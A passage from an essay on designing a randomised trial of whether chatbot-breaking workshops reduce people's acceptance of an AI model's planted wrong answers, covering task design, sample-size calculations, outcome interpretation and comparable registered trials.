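Afterwards, everyone does a paid office job with help from an assistant. They might, for instance, answer letters to an imaginary housing office, which involves looking up rules, adding up payments, summarising documents and counting things in photographs. The assistant gives 40 answers, of which eight are wrong. The researchers script all 40 in advance so that everyone sees the same ones, and they take the errors from mistakes that current models have made. Participants can check most answers against a folder of documents. The researchers record which answers end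 up in the finished letters.

In *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, Bedard (2026) registered a plan for a similar trial, which would test managers in human resources and finance by having them review documents with planted errors. Some would hear that an AI tool had written the drafts, and others that a human or an "AI employee" had. Unlike most people who ask an assistant for help, the managers would know that they were reviewing someone's work.

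At a more realistic error rate of 3%, people would need to see about 267 answers to encounter eight wrong ones. A rate of one in five may make participants more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. That suspicion would affect all four groups, so comparing them would still be fair, but their acceptance rates might not apply to everyday life.

Four of the eight errors should resemble failures from the workshop, such as a miscount or a false claim that the assistant accepts from a letter. The other four should be kinds that didn't come up there, such as a wrong date. If people catch more of the first kind but not the second, the lesson hasn't transferred to new kinds of error.

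Participants would do the job once on the day of the session and again about six weeks later, with new letters. Half should get one set of letters first and half the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for improvement. A random half of each group should also skip the first round of work, because repeated tests seem to have prolonged the effect of *Bad News* by reminding players of the game.

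*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) shows how the order of tasks can make a result hard to interpret. In an experiment on checking health claims, people answered the first four test questions with an AI's help and the last four without it. Accuracy fell from 89% to 69% in one group and from 92% to 64% in another. But the researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop came from losing the AI, because people may also have been tired or still influenced by the earlier questions.

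Participants mustn't know that the researchers are studying reliance. Someone who has just spent an hour breaking a chatbot and is then given work to do with one will probably guess, so the first round of work may exaggerate the benefit. The second round should therefore provide the main result, and a different team should send the invitation to it. Like Puppart and Aru, the researchers could use a cover story and tell people the real purpose at the end. Questionnaires about trust should wait until all the work is done, since they would give the purpose away. Because the housing office is imaginary, a participant who accepts an error harms no tenant.

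### How many people?

The number of people a trial needs depends on how much they differ from one another. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, the share of wrong answers that a student accepted had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Suppose a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in that share, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. With σ for the standard deviation and δ for the difference to detect, the number of people in each group is

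$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 29^2}{10^2}\approx 132$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

This assumes that the researchers assign each person separately. If they assign whole classes, they need more people, because classmates share a teacher and influence one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between classes. For classes of m people, the sample has to grow by a factor of

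$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+19\times 0.05=1.95$$

if there are 20 people in a class and ρ is 0.05.

| Difference to detect (percentage points) | People per group, assigned separately | People per group, in classes of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 18 | 35 |
| 10 | 132 | 258 |
| 5 | 528 | 1,030 |

The first row is about the size of the Estonian experiment. But the difference between breaking a model and another hands-on lesson may well be smaller than 10 points, and detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many people as detecting a 10-point one.

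Some participants won't come back for the second round. In the experiment on health claims, 474 of 552 people returned after a median of eight days, a loss of 14%. Over six weeks, a quarter might drop out. If 15 people remain in each class of 20, the factor falls to 1.7 and the trial needs about 225 people per group at the end. It would therefore need to start with 15 classes per group, or 60 classes and 1,200 people in all.

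A standard deviation estimated from 36 students is uncertain. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 38 points, which would change the 132 to between about 85 and 225, so a pilot study would be well worth running.

Asking people to judge more wrong answers also reduces the number of people needed. Each Estonian student judged only four, so much of the 29-point standard deviation was luck. With eight, it would probably be about 24 points, and 88 people per group would be enough if the researchers assigned each person separately. But the larger group size is safer because the test of transfer has only four errors of each kind.

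### Success, distrust or entertainment

Suppose that six weeks later, people who did the unrelated task accept 90% of the assistant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Here are three results the workshop might have.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |
| Workshop, success | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |
| Workshop, general distrust | 85% | 50% | 1.04 |
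| Workshop, entertainment only | 90% | 60% | 1.03 |

As with results A and B, we can't distinguish general distrust from success by looking only at the wrong answers. When people distrust the model in general, they avoid two wrong answers in every 100 but also reject four right ones.

The warning sign is a drop of just 5 points in the acceptance of right answers, which a small trial would miss, so the job includes 32 right answers. With 132 people per group, the 95% interval for this difference would extend roughly 3 points either way, narrow enough to distinguish a 5-point drop from none. Before the trial starts, the researchers should commit to calling the workshop a success only if people accept fewer wrong answers, d′ rises and the interval rules out a 5-point drop in the acceptance of right ones.

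If the workshop was only entertainment, people would enjoy it, say they had learned a lot and perhaps report less trust in AI, but accept the same answers as everyone else. A non-significant result wouldn't establish this, because the interval for wrong answers would extend about 7 points either way. A difference close to zero would therefore rule out a 10-point benefit but not a 5-point one. The workshop could also make people overconfident, leading them to accept more wrong answers than before.

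Comparing the attackers with the other two groups would show what caused any success. If the readers do as well as the attackers, organisers could hand out the conversations instead. If both hands-on groups do better than the readers, the benefit comes from practice rather than from attacking. Even then, the attack might be worth keeping if it attracts people who would never come to an ordinary lesson. A trial that pays everyone to attend can't measure that, so the researchers should also advertise the sessions to the public and count who turns up.

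### Trials with some of these parts

No registered trial seems to compare breaking a model with other lessons and then measure reliance. The closest is *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026), which assigned 24 classes of 20 vocational students in Chongqing to career-planning lessons. Some classes used AI, some learned a five-step procedure for making decisions, some did both and some did neither. Students who had used AI later judged ten fixed pieces of advice. Some were sound, and the rest contained factual errors, overlooked a constraint, clashed with the person's values or lacked necessary information. Students also took a delayed test, but without AI.

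Xiong registered the trial only after finishing it, so readers can't be sure that the analysis followed the original plan. The registry doesn't give results. More students dropped out of the group that had only used AI. In that group, 103 of 120 students judged the advice, compared with 114 of 120 in the group that had learned the procedure. If the missing students were the less careful ones, the group that had only used AI would look better than it was. With six classes per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, if students varied as much as those in Estonia.

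Other trials measure whether people use AI productively. *AI Match* (Del Rio-Chanona, Piyapromdee and Weidmann, 2026) compares brief practical training with another activity and records how well people solve problems with and without AI. The main outcomes in *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar and colleagues, 2026) are the quality of students' prompts and their closed-book exam results.

The trial closest in scale is Swiss. In *Using Generative AI Well*, Brenøe and Thieme (2026) plan to recruit about 2,200 pupils from 74 schools and give half of the schools a 90-minute workshop on generative AI. They also assume an intraclass correlation of 0.05, but for schools rather than classes. They will measure the quality of pupils' job applications, their performance in mock interviews and whether they find a place in further education. Adding an hour of work with planted errors to such a trial would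 cost far less than recruiting 60 classes for a new one.
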